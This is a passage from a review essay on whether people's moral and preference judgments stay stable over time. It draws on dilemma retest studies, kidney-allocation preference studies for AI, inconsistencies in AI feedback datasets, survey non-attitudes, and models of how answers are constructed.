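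Answers to sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their test-retest correlations for the dilemmas with published ones for other moral measures, which ranged from 0.44, for an interview about moral reasoning, to 0.82, for agreement with general statements about purity. The comparison is rough, since the studies had different participants and methods. But it probably isn't biased in the dilemmas' favour, because questionnaires of this kind generally combine several answers into one score, which should make them look more stable than a single rating of one case.

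### Whether people had changed their minds

Philosophers recommend changing a verdict after thinking of a better argument. To find out how often people had done this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same participants back for a third session a week after the second, and included 241 of them in the analysis. Participants reversed 12% of their verdicts between the second and third sessions.

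Participants who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing one again between the second and third. The researchers had expected a change made for a reason to last, so this result counts against the idea that participants changed their minds once, after careful thought. However, a person who was still weighing up the arguments could also change sides twice.

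They also expected reflective and open-minded people to change their verdicts more often. Scores on three standard tests of these traits barely predicted how often people did so, but one of the tests was too unreliable in this sample for its result to mean much.

Finally, they asked people directly. Almost half said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas outside the study, and 16% said that doing so had changed their mind about at least one. That 16% accounted for about 19% of the reversals, so they reversed their verdicts hardly more often than everyone else. This is the strongest evidence that most reversals had nothing to do with reasons, though it relies on people noticing and remembering that they had changed their minds, and some may not have.

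People may also have been more confident the second time and given stronger ratings. But this can't explain why someone would switch sides, and among people who stayed on the same side, only 45% of the changes were towards stronger ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people may not take imaginary dilemmas seriously and may be steadier in real life. This is a more serious possibility, and their experiment could not test it.

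### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers have proposed using AI systems that reflect people's moral views to help allocate scarce donor kidneys. Developers usually collect these views in a single session. Boerstler and colleagues ran two small studies, each with ten sessions over two weeks, to find out whether one session is enough. They analysed the answers of 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

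Here are two of the repeated pairs from the second study:

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

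Average response stability was 99% for the easy pair and 86% for the hard one. The other easy pairs in this study also scored above 99%, and the other hard pairs scored 86% and 88%. In both pairs in the table, the two options differ in all five characteristics, so the gap can't be due to the amount of information people had to compare.

The near-even split on the hard pair must mostly reflect disagreement between people who each usually repeated their own answer. Average stability on that pair was 86%. If everyone had been undecided and answered almost at random, it would have been about 59% with 20 repeats. Still, only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

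Inattention is the obvious alternative explanation, and Boerstler and colleagues checked for it in several ways. They discarded any session in which a participant gave a kidney to someone whose life the transplant would have shortened by years. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse were probably rare. Careless answers also tend to be quick, but on the hard pair in the table, people seem to have hesitated before departing from their usual choice. They took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. A few long distractions can't explain the difference, because the median was also higher (8 seconds against 6).

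What they hesitated over was probably a close call. Boerstler and colleagues used a standard statistical model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which each characteristic F has a weight β and the patient with the higher total tends to win:

ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

If the patients' totals are equal, a person chooses A half the time. If A is ahead by 2, the person chooses A 88% of the time, and if A is ahead by 4, 98% of the time. When the researchers estimated each participant's weights, participants were less stable on the hard pairs whose totals were close under their own weights (r = 0.43). This is somewhat circular, because the estimates used all of a person's choices, including the repeated ones whose stability they were supposed to explain.

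Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney may also pick a different one when asked again, without having changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this person's way of deciding could be stable, although the choice would matter to the two patients.

The main study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed responses from the 404 who completed at least three and passed all the attention checks. The patients now had eight characteristics, including their past drinking and violent crimes, and each session showed six repeated pairs twice. In the easiest pairs, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

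On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. With six to ten repeats per person, choosing by coin toss would have given 34% to 38%, so answers to the least stable pair were a little over halfway from perfect consistency to chance. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so the rates for everyone recruited could well be higher.

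Stability was again lower for pairs with more trade-offs. It was also lower for pairs that were close according to the participant's own weights, which the researchers this time estimated only from non-repeated pairs. This removes the most direct circularity, but some remains, because a person who answers erratically throughout will get small estimated weights, which make every pair look close. The contrast between pairs split seven to one and pairs split four to four is better evidence, because the researchers fixed it in advance.

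All of the pairs described the same kind of decision, one that real hospitals face regularly but that presumably few participants had ever faced. The easy and hard pairs were therefore about equally unfamiliar, but the stability of participants' answers differed greatly between them.

### Decision rules that shift between sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also investigated whether participants' way of deciding changed between sessions, which answers to repeated pairs don't show. They trained a separate statistical model on each participant's choices in each session, then used the models to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from two sessions made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people.

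People agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models compared within one person contained more estimation error. Each used data from a single session, while the models of different people used data from all of their sessions. To measure the effect of this error, the researchers invented a chooser who always followed a fixed list of rules. Even this chooser's models matched each other on only 89% of pairs. About half of the apparent inconsistency in people's rules may therefore come from estimating them with only 60 choices.

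Keswani and colleagues used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models score 0.6 if they agree on 80% of pairs when chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Scores were slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (the correlation was −0.12), so people's rules seemed to drift a little over two weeks.

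The researchers then divided participants at the median, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of their rules:

| Answers | Rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important characteristic |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but began with a more complicated rule |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many characteristics in much the same way |
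| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept weighing many characteristics but changed their weights |

These labels are relative, since a median split puts half the participants on the unsteady side however steady they are. Keswani and colleagues also cite a strong rise over time (r = 0.74) in how far the last group's weights had moved. But their measure adds up the changes since the first session, so it can only go up. It is more useful to compare this group with the others, whose weights moved less.

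People who simplified their rule may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely would expect of people who are new to a kind of choice. An AI system should learn from their early answers if they were tired, but from their later ones if they had formed a clearer view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. But in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third session, few of the people who reversed their verdicts said they had changed their minds for a reason, so asking may not explain much of the instability.

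People whose answers and rules were unsteady were also harder to predict. The researchers trained two types of neural network on individual participants and adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using choices from all participants. One type of individual network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people with unsteady answers and rules than for people with steady ones. For GPT-2 the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

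Much of this gap is unavoidable and doesn't mean the networks learned the wrong values. If someone makes their usual choice on a pair 80% of the time, a model given only the pair can't predict more than 80% of their choices on it. A better sign of real change is that predictions for the least stable group got worse over time, clearly so for networks trained on three of the first four sessions. Random error alone would make predictions equally bad the next day and the next week, unless people also became more erratic as the study went on.

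### Repeated ratings in AI feedback data

The kidney studies repeated questions on purpose. Datasets for training and testing language models rarely do, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for accidental repeats. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

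In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. The most striking one was an exchange of greetings. The user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types:

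| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting |
| Constructed judgment | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues noticed that all the greetings and other routine exchanges were non-attitudes, and took this as a sign that their categories were meaningful. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so the pattern is largely a product of the method. As they acknowledge, they also looked only at inconsistent cases from PRISM, which contains more than 68,000 scored replies, so their results can't show how common non-attitudes are.

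The ratings may not have been independent judgments of the same thing either. PRISM participants first saw up to four replies from different models side by side, and a greeting that looks good next to an error message may look dull next to a warmer greeting. From the second message onwards, they saw two replies from the same model, which could be identical. Several of the 44 cases are mid-conversation remarks that nobody is likely to have typed twice, so people may have been scoring two identical replies on the same screen, perhaps feeling they ought to prefer one. Giving those replies different scores would be odd, but it wouldn't show that people's views changed over time.

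PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find requests with similar meanings, which produced seven pairs. Across these pairs, 36% of people's paired ratings differed by at least 15 points, but the researchers themselves judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that ought to affect the rating. In one pair, for example, both requests were about gaining children's trust online, but one concerned children under 12 and the other concerned teenagers.

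The three pairs that they considered equivalent are more informative:

| Subject of both requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Raising a nuclear reactor's power | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

When judging the app, more than a fifth of people rated one version much higher than the other. Their differences cancelled out, so a group comparison would have made the judgments look almost perfectly stable.

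Both reactor requests asked how to change boron levels, which help control the reaction, while defeating the reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first request 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to wording, since one request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown. However, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and could keep two of them. If both requests came from the same original, they were supposed to differ in harmfulness. That may partly justify the 15-point gap between the averages, but a 100-point gap is much harder to justify.

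In the paper's best-known result, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. A rater can therefore count as inconsistent without ever rating the same request differently. For example, someone who gives all three of a mild, a borderline and a dangerous question about self-harm a 90 will look consistent, while someone who reads them carefully and gives them 10, 50 and 90 will have widely varying ratings.

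This also casts doubt on the finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, but people who treat everything on a sensitive subject as very harmful tend to give high ratings that vary little. Although the paper describes 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

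The 18.6% may be too high as well. In the detailed results, which simulate panels of five raters, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The total, 28, is 18.7% of the 150 requests, so the 18.6% may combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts, especially with panels this small.

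Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain their results, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording. But people may pay less attention to a greeting because it doesn't matter, so inattention could also make inconsistency vary with content. The response times in the kidney studies are better evidence that people can be inconsistent while paying attention.

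Few of the unstable answers in the kidney and feedback studies involved far-fetched cases. People hesitated between patients with similar claims, or judged an evasive reply about a celebrity differently depending on what they were looking for. The greeting, a very ordinary question, received scores across almost the entire scale.

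## Whether unfamiliarity itself makes answers less stable

People can rate even a greeting inconsistently, so unfamiliarity is not the only cause of unstable answers, but it may be one. To find out, a researcher would have to vary how familiar a case is while keeping it equally difficult, clear and important to the person answering. The experiments on bets, trolleys and kidneys didn't do this. Some survey researchers and economists have come closer, usually while studying something else.

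### Policies that people had hardly thought about

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964 and found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have taken the same side. Loyalty to a political party was much steadier. Among the policy questions, answers were steadiest on school desegregation, less steady on foreign aid, and least steady on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse suspected that many people thought about that last question only when an interviewer asked it.

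Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the long argument over what these figures mean. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have differed more after four years than after two, but they didn't. Converse concluded that the public consisted mainly of two groups. One had settled opinions that never changed, and the other had no opinion and answered at random, so its members gave non-attitudes. If a share s of people are settled and the rest toss coins, then

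s + (1 − s)/2

of them will take the same side twice. For this to equal 13 in 20, s must be 30%. On the power and housing question, Converse's model fitted the data almost perfectly, and he put the settled group at less than a fifth of the electorate.

Several critics, including Christopher Achen, blamed the questions. In their view most people had real and stable attitudes, which vague questions recorded with a lot of error. This also explains why the answers were no further apart after four years, because random error doesn't grow with time. Suppose that half the public leans each way on a yes-or-no question, and that everyone gives the answer they lean towards about 77.4% of the time. The two accounts then predict the following:

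| Share of people on the same side in | 30% settled, the rest toss coins | Everyone leans, with error |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Three interviews | 48% | 48% |
| Four interviews | 39% | 36% |

In this simplified case, the two accounts make the same predictions until the fourth interview, and Converse had only three. A good fit to his model is therefore weaker evidence for non-attitudes than it seems. Smith thinks the sharp division into two groups is a mistake, and that people range from having no view, through weak and confused views, to firm ones.

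Converse's better argument came from people who had brought up a subject, such as race relations, without being prompted by the interviewer. Their answers to the policy question about that subject were far more consistent than other people's, and almost as consistent as people's answers about their party. Everyone had answered the same question, so bad wording can't fully explain the inconsistency, although a vague question may be clearer to someone who follows the debate. But people who raise a subject unprompted usually care about it as well as knowing about it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the subject's importance to them.

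Converse also guessed that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep the same position after two years. Smith points out that nobody had asked those members twice, and that the questions put to politicians were often noticeably different.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and a third of them gave an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that hardly anyone had heard of, and 26% to 31% gave an opinion. In both studies, the share fell to about one in ten when interviewers told people beforehand that they could say they had no opinion.

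Many people also hide their lack of an opinion on ordinary subjects. Smith reports that offering a "don't know" option typically raises the share who give that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked people how liberal or conservative they were, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%.

Many answers about invented laws aren't random. One of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many people seem to have supported it because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, which they favoured. Smith expected such answers to be related to people's other opinions and to be somewhat consistent over time.

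British data support his reading. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that people were more likely to give an opinion on a nonexistent issue if they were more interested in politics, and less likely if they knew more about politics. Respondents looked for a likely meaning and answered in line with their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day. The link with interest was stronger when people had to state their interest first, perhaps because it is awkward to claim an interest in politics and then admit having no opinion.

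Someone who has never heard of a law could therefore give the same answer about it every time, if they always guess its meaning in the same way and their general outlook does not change. People do something similar with real policies. Smith's example is a free-market conservative who opposes a rise in the minimum wage without knowing what the minimum wage is. But if people know only a law's name, a different name could easily produce a different opinion, and consistent answers under the first name would not reveal this.

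These surveys measured how many people answer when they know nothing about the subject, but not how often they change their answers. They also don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of low stakes, since supporting an imaginary act has no consequences for the respondent.

"Don't know" answers are an imperfect guide to unfamiliarity too, because people also use them when a question is difficult. In the 1956 election survey, about 60% of the people who did not take a side on an issue said they had no opinion, but 34% said they were not sure or that it depended. In a survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of those who answered "don't know" were torn between the options. A researcher who treats all these people as unfamiliar with the subject will misclassify many who have thought about it and can see both sides.

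Schuman and Presser's findings, described in Smith's review, also count against a simple link between ignorance and instability. More often than not, question wording and context affected educated and politically involved people about as much as everyone else, though survey researchers had long assumed that uninformed people would be swayed the most. When there was a difference, it usually went in the expected direction. For instance, adding a counterargument to a question influenced less educated people more. Education is only a rough stand-in for familiarity with a subject, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause of these effects, education should have mattered more often.

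### Strange noises and ordinary microwaves

Experiments on products allow closer control. Coupey, Irwin and Payne (1998), in *Product Category Familiarity and Preference Construction*, compared choosing with matching, the two tasks that produced different answers about road safety programmes. In all three studies, the effect of the task depended on how familiar people were with the type of product. The third study tested whether familiarity and the task together change the weight people give to each feature. This is direct evidence that familiarity affects procedure invariance, but the interaction doesn't by itself show that answers about unfamiliar products are less consistent. Types of product that differ in familiarity may also differ in how complicated they are and how much people care about them.

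Hoeffler and Ariely asked 84 students to choose between harsh artificial noises that were unfamiliar to all of them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they added towards the student's pay. Students first had 20 rounds of practice, in which some only read descriptions of the noises, some heard them, and others chose between two noises and then heard the one they had chosen. All of them then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, heard each noise they picked, and divided 100 points among the noises to show how much they liked each one. A choice counted as a violation if the student later gave more points to the rejected noise than to the chosen one. Among students who had practised by hearing the noises, violations fell from 35% of choices at the start to 21% at the end. Random choices would have produced about 50%.

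In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices violated their own ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would do so about two thirds of the time, so the students began only a little better than chance.

Practice appeared to make people's preferences more stable in both cases, but the ratings always came last, so the later choices were also closer to them in time. If the students' preferences had drifted at a constant rate throughout, their later choices would still have matched the final ratings better than their early ones. To rule this out, Hoeffler and Ariely would have needed to repeat some choices after the same interval early and late in the session.

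Students were nearer to chance in the experiment with microwaves, a common kitchen appliance, than in the one with noises they had never heard before. The comparison is rough, because only the noises had real consequences and the two experiments used different numbers of options. Still, a choice about a familiar object can involve a trade-off that is unfamiliar, or just difficult. Every oven with more capacity and power also cost more, and people can know what a microwave does without knowing how much extra power is worth.

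### The value of a landscape nobody has bought

Economists face the problem of unfamiliar goods when they try to put a price on something like a clean river. No one has ever bought one, so economists ask people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. In one common version, the interviewer asks whether a person would pay a certain amount, then asks about a higher amount if the answer is yes or a lower one if it is no. The first amount often works as an anchor, as the social security numbers did for wine and keyboards.

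Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, used this format to test whether people know their values before the first question, discover them with practice, or build consistent values on an arbitrary first number. The results went against the first and third theories. As people repeated and learned the task, their answers moved towards what standard economics would expect, and the usual anchoring pattern did not persist.

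This is the strongest evidence so far that practice reduces instability, but it conflicts with the experiments of Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which two groups still asked different prices to listen to the same noise after nine rounds. Repetition evidently doesn't always remove the effect of an anchor. It is also unclear whether people became more familiar with the river or only with answering valuation questions.

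Consistent answers are not enough to show that someone has discovered a value. In *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, Aravena, Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish people who discover a value through experience from people whose equally consistent answers depend on the last amount they heard. To tell them apart, a researcher has to start different people at different amounts and check whether their answers converge.

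Other economists have looked at experience more directly. Czajkowski, Hanley and Lariviere (2014), in *The effects of experience on preferences*, estimated how predictable people's choices about environmental goods were. Their measure, called scale, multiplies the difference in value between two options in a model like the one for the kidney choices:

ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = σ (V_A − V_B)

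If A is ahead by 1 and σ is 1, a person chooses A 73% of the time. If σ is 2, the figure is 88%. Czajkowski and colleagues found strong evidence that σ rises with experience. This could happen because people become more consistent, but it could also happen because experienced people pay more attention to the features in the researchers' model and less to things the researchers know nothing about.

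Similarly, *Respondent experience and contingent valuation of environmental goods* reports less unexplained variation in the values of people with more experience, and a jump in values between people with no experience and people with a little. That variation is between people with different views, so it can shrink without any one person's answers becoming more stable. Self-selection is also a problem here, as it was in Converse's data. People who like fishing go to rivers, and they end up knowing and caring more about rivers than people who stay at home.

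### Clear cases and confident answers

Clarity seems to predict steady answers better than familiarity does. Wright's participants gave steadier and more confident answers about clear cases, such as the chemist who knows about the poisonous gas and the man who guesses a coin toss, than about the man whose rewired brain gives him beliefs about the temperature.

These cases differ in more than clarity. A brain rewired by a falling rock is far-fetched, unlike a coin toss. When nearly everyone gives the same answer to a case, there is also little room for a previous case to change that answer. The larger replications found at most an inconsistent order effect for the temperature case, which casts doubt on the instability that low confidence was supposed to predict.

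Confidence can also be a poor guide to consistency. Some of Hoeffler and Ariely's students practised on easy pairs of noises, which were equally loud and long but paid different amounts, while others practised on pairs with real trade-offs. All the students then made the same 45 choices. Those with easy practice were more confident in these choices but no more consistent. The total number of violations did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Hoeffler and Ariely thought the pattern over time favoured those with hard practice. Easy practice may have made students think they knew what they liked, even though it had not required them to make any trade-offs.

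Similarly, students who had heard the noises beforehand started out confident and became less so as they faced real trade-offs, even though they committed fewer violations. A drop in confidence may sometimes mean that a person has noticed how hard a decision is. Confidence may therefore be useful for telling obvious cases from doubtful ones, but much less useful for comparing people with different kinds of practice.

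### When people don't believe the story

People may not accept the premises of a far-fetched case, a problem that a merely unfamiliar case doesn't cause. In experiments published in 2018, Ryazanov and colleagues found that people replaced the outcomes stipulated in moral dilemmas with outcomes they considered more likely. Körner and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were more inclined to stick to a moral rule, and refuse to sacrifice someone, when a dilemma was implausible. The people who turned down Nozick's experience machine because it might break were doing something similar.

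Footbridge shows how this could affect a verdict. The story says that the man's body will stop the trolley, but a reader may privately give it a probability p. If the reader pushes him, he dies for certain and the five die with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of deaths is

1 + 5(1 − p)

If nobody pushes, five people die. Pushing therefore saves lives on average only if p, the chance that the plan works, is above 20%. A reader who cares only about the number of deaths, and who thinks the plan has a 10% chance of working, should refuse to push. Someone with a rule against killing would give the same answer, so the two are hard to tell apart from their answers to this case.

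If everyone doubts the story to the same degree, the error is systematic, and answers could misrepresent people's values while remaining perfectly stable. If instead the same reader puts p at 10% one week and 30% the next, the verdict will flip although the reader's values haven't changed. In that case, strangeness would directly make answers unstable. Ryazanov and Körner's experiments concern which answer people give, not whether they would give it again. Answers to sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable over a week as other measures of moral opinion, so the available comparison shows no sign of a large effect.

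A case can be familiar and still implausible, and the two problems, unfamiliarity and implausibility, may call for different remedies. Reading about Footbridge repeatedly makes it familiar, but doesn't make it more believable that a man could stop a trolley.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to make answers unstable, since people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy kidney pairs. Difficulty does reduce stability, as the hard pairs showed. It is unclear whether unfamiliarity makes answers to difficult cases even less stable. Evidence from practice and from people who know a subject well suggests that it does, but in nearly all of this evidence, the more knowledgeable people also had more interest, more practice at the task, or less time between the answers being compared.

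A better experiment would randomly assign which problem each participant becomes familiar with. Researchers could invent two problems, such as how to allocate places on the boats leaving a flooded island and how to divide a stock of rare seeds among villages. Over several sessions, half of the participants would learn about the island and the other half about the seeds, without judging any cases. Everyone would then judge cases of both kinds, and judge them again a week later. All participants would answer identically worded questions, but each question would concern a problem familiar to only half of them.

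Within each problem, the researchers could vary difficulty as in the kidney studies, by changing how many considerations favour each side. They could vary clarity by leaving out a relevant fact, and stakes by letting some choices decide where a real donation goes. They would have to test far-fetchedness separately, by presenting the same trade-off once as the result of an ordinary accident and once as the result of a bizarre one, and asking people how likely they think the stated outcome is. Learning about the island may also make people care about it, so the researchers would have to measure interest as well.

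With invented figures for how many verdicts people reverse, the main possibilities look like this:

| | Familiar, easy | New, easy | Familiar, hard | New, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only difficulty matters | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Only unfamiliarity matters | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Unfamiliarity makes hard cases worse | 2% | 2% | 14% | 20% |

The kidney studies already make the second row very unlikely. To distinguish the first row from the third, the researchers would have to detect a difference between 14% and 20% on the hard cases. That would take about 600 people in each group if each person judged one hard case, and fewer if each judged several.

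## How an answer is put together: models and their predictions

In May 1987, an American teacher told an interviewer that the government should spend more on public services, because schools were in crisis and any cut would make things worse. A month later, asked the same question, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big. This time the teacher didn't mention schools. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, used this case to illustrate a model of what happens between hearing a question and answering it. Psychologists have proposed several other models, which make different predictions about when an answer will change.

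### Averaging whatever comes to mind

According to Zaller and Feldman, most people have reasons to favour each side of most political issues. They call these reasons "considerations". The teacher cared about schools but disliked big government, and had probably never needed to decide which mattered more. When asked a question, a person recalls a few considerations, especially ones they have thought about recently, averages them and picks the answer that fits.

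Suppose that 80% of someone's considerations favour "yes". If she recalls only one each time, she will say yes 80% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will differ 32% of the time. If she recalls an odd number n and goes with the majority, her chance of saying yes is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

where p is the share of her considerations that favour yes. The chance that two answers differ is 2P(1 − P):

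| Mix of considerations | One recalled | Three recalled | Nine recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60:40 | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| 80:20 | 32% | 19% | 4% |
| 90:10 | 18% | 5% | under 1% |

Recalling more considerations makes a big difference for someone with a lopsided mix, but very little for someone whose mix is close to even. A person with a 60:40 mix would have to recall about 35 considerations to bring the figure down to 20%.

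To test the model, Zaller and Feldman interviewed people twice, a month apart. People answered three policy questions and said what came to mind, and coders sorted the remarks by which side each one favoured. Among people whose remarks were evenly split, 50% to 63% took the same side both times, depending on the question and the format. Among people whose remarks all pointed one way, 73% to 96% did. The model predicts 50% for the first group and 100% for the second. Zaller and Feldman attribute the shortfall to coding errors, which is plausible, since coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the remarks. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 16 people each.

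The model also explains order effects, because an earlier question can bring a consideration to mind. If that consideration fills one of the three places with a reason to say no, the person will say yes only if both other considerations favour it, which has probability p². For someone with a 60:40 mix, the chance of a yes falls from 65% to 36%, while someone whose own considerations all favour yes is unaffected. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1989. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it very important, and had no effect on anyone else.

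Discussing both sides of a question before answering it should have brought more considerations to mind and made people's answers steadier, but this prediction failed. Half of the participants had to do this for each question, and their answers in the two interviews were less closely correlated than other people's in eight of nine comparisons. This is partly because the other participants could say they had no interest in the question. Many of the less informed did, which left a group with firmer views. Zaller and Feldman also mention experiments by Tim Wilson and colleagues in which people who had to explain their attitudes gave reasons that were easy to put into words and neglected their feelings. Someone who recalls more considerations from an unrepresentative selection won't necessarily give a steadier answer. In a later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller stood by the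 sampling model but thought his book on it had given too little weight to opinions that people may be unable to articulate.

### The order in which reasons come to mind

Eric Johnson, Elke Weber and colleagues developed query theory, in which the order of recall also matters. A person deciding whether to sell a mug asks themselves why they should keep it, and then why they should take the money. Answering one question makes it harder to recall answers to the other. Suppose someone knows six equally good reasons for each side, but recalls four for the side they start with and only two for the other. They will lean towards the side they considered first.

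Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested this in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). People who have just received a mug typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as other people would accept instead of a mug. The owners tended to think first about the mug's attractions, and the others about the money. When the researchers had each group consider these in the opposite order, the gap disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who hadn't been given anything.

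The wording of a question can affect which considerations people think of first. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), Hardisty, Johnson and Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a charge for its carbon emissions. Calling the charge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the choices of Republicans and independents but not those of Democrats. The label also affected whether people first thought of reasons for or against the product with the charge, and this effect depended on their politics.

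Query theory is mainly about memory, so it applies less directly when the question includes all the relevant facts, as the description of a bet does. A trolley problem also includes the facts, but readers still have to think of reasons why those facts matter.

### Ratings that move towards the choice

In constraint satisfaction models, a growing preference enables people to make close decisions. The features of the options push a person towards one of them, and the preference then makes that option's good features look better and its drawbacks less important, until it is clearly ahead. For example, a house-hunter who loves a home's garden may start to find its small kitchen cosy.

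Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, investigated how long these changes last. They had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as a long commute or a private office, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two offers. One had better pay and more holiday, while the other had a shorter commute and a private office instead of a cubicle. They rated the features again immediately after choosing, and once more a week later, when they read that both companies had moved out of state. A second experiment, with 82 students, added another pair of jobs and shortened the delay to 10 to 15 minutes. These figures show how far the average ratings favoured the job that each student chose:

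| | Before the choice | At the choice | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, one week's delay | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| First pair, up to 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Second pair, 10 minutes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

On average, the students already leaned towards the job they went on to choose, so the process amplified their preferences rather than reversing them. Simon and colleagues concluded that the changes fade quickly. The middle row is an exception because the ratings of students who chose the better-paid job stayed inflated, which Simon and colleagues could not explain. The students had also rated how much weight they would give to each aspect of a job, and these weights recovered less well than the ratings of the features did. For the aspects on which their chosen job was worse, the average weight fell from 5.7 to 4.6 out of 8 and was still only 4.8 a week later.

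If the changes do fade, someone who faces the same close decision again will start near the balance point and could end up just as firmly on the other side. That would fit Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that people who reversed a verdict after a week moved, on average, more than half the length of the scale. But Simon and colleagues never asked anyone to make the same choice twice, so this remains a guess.

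### Reading one case into the next

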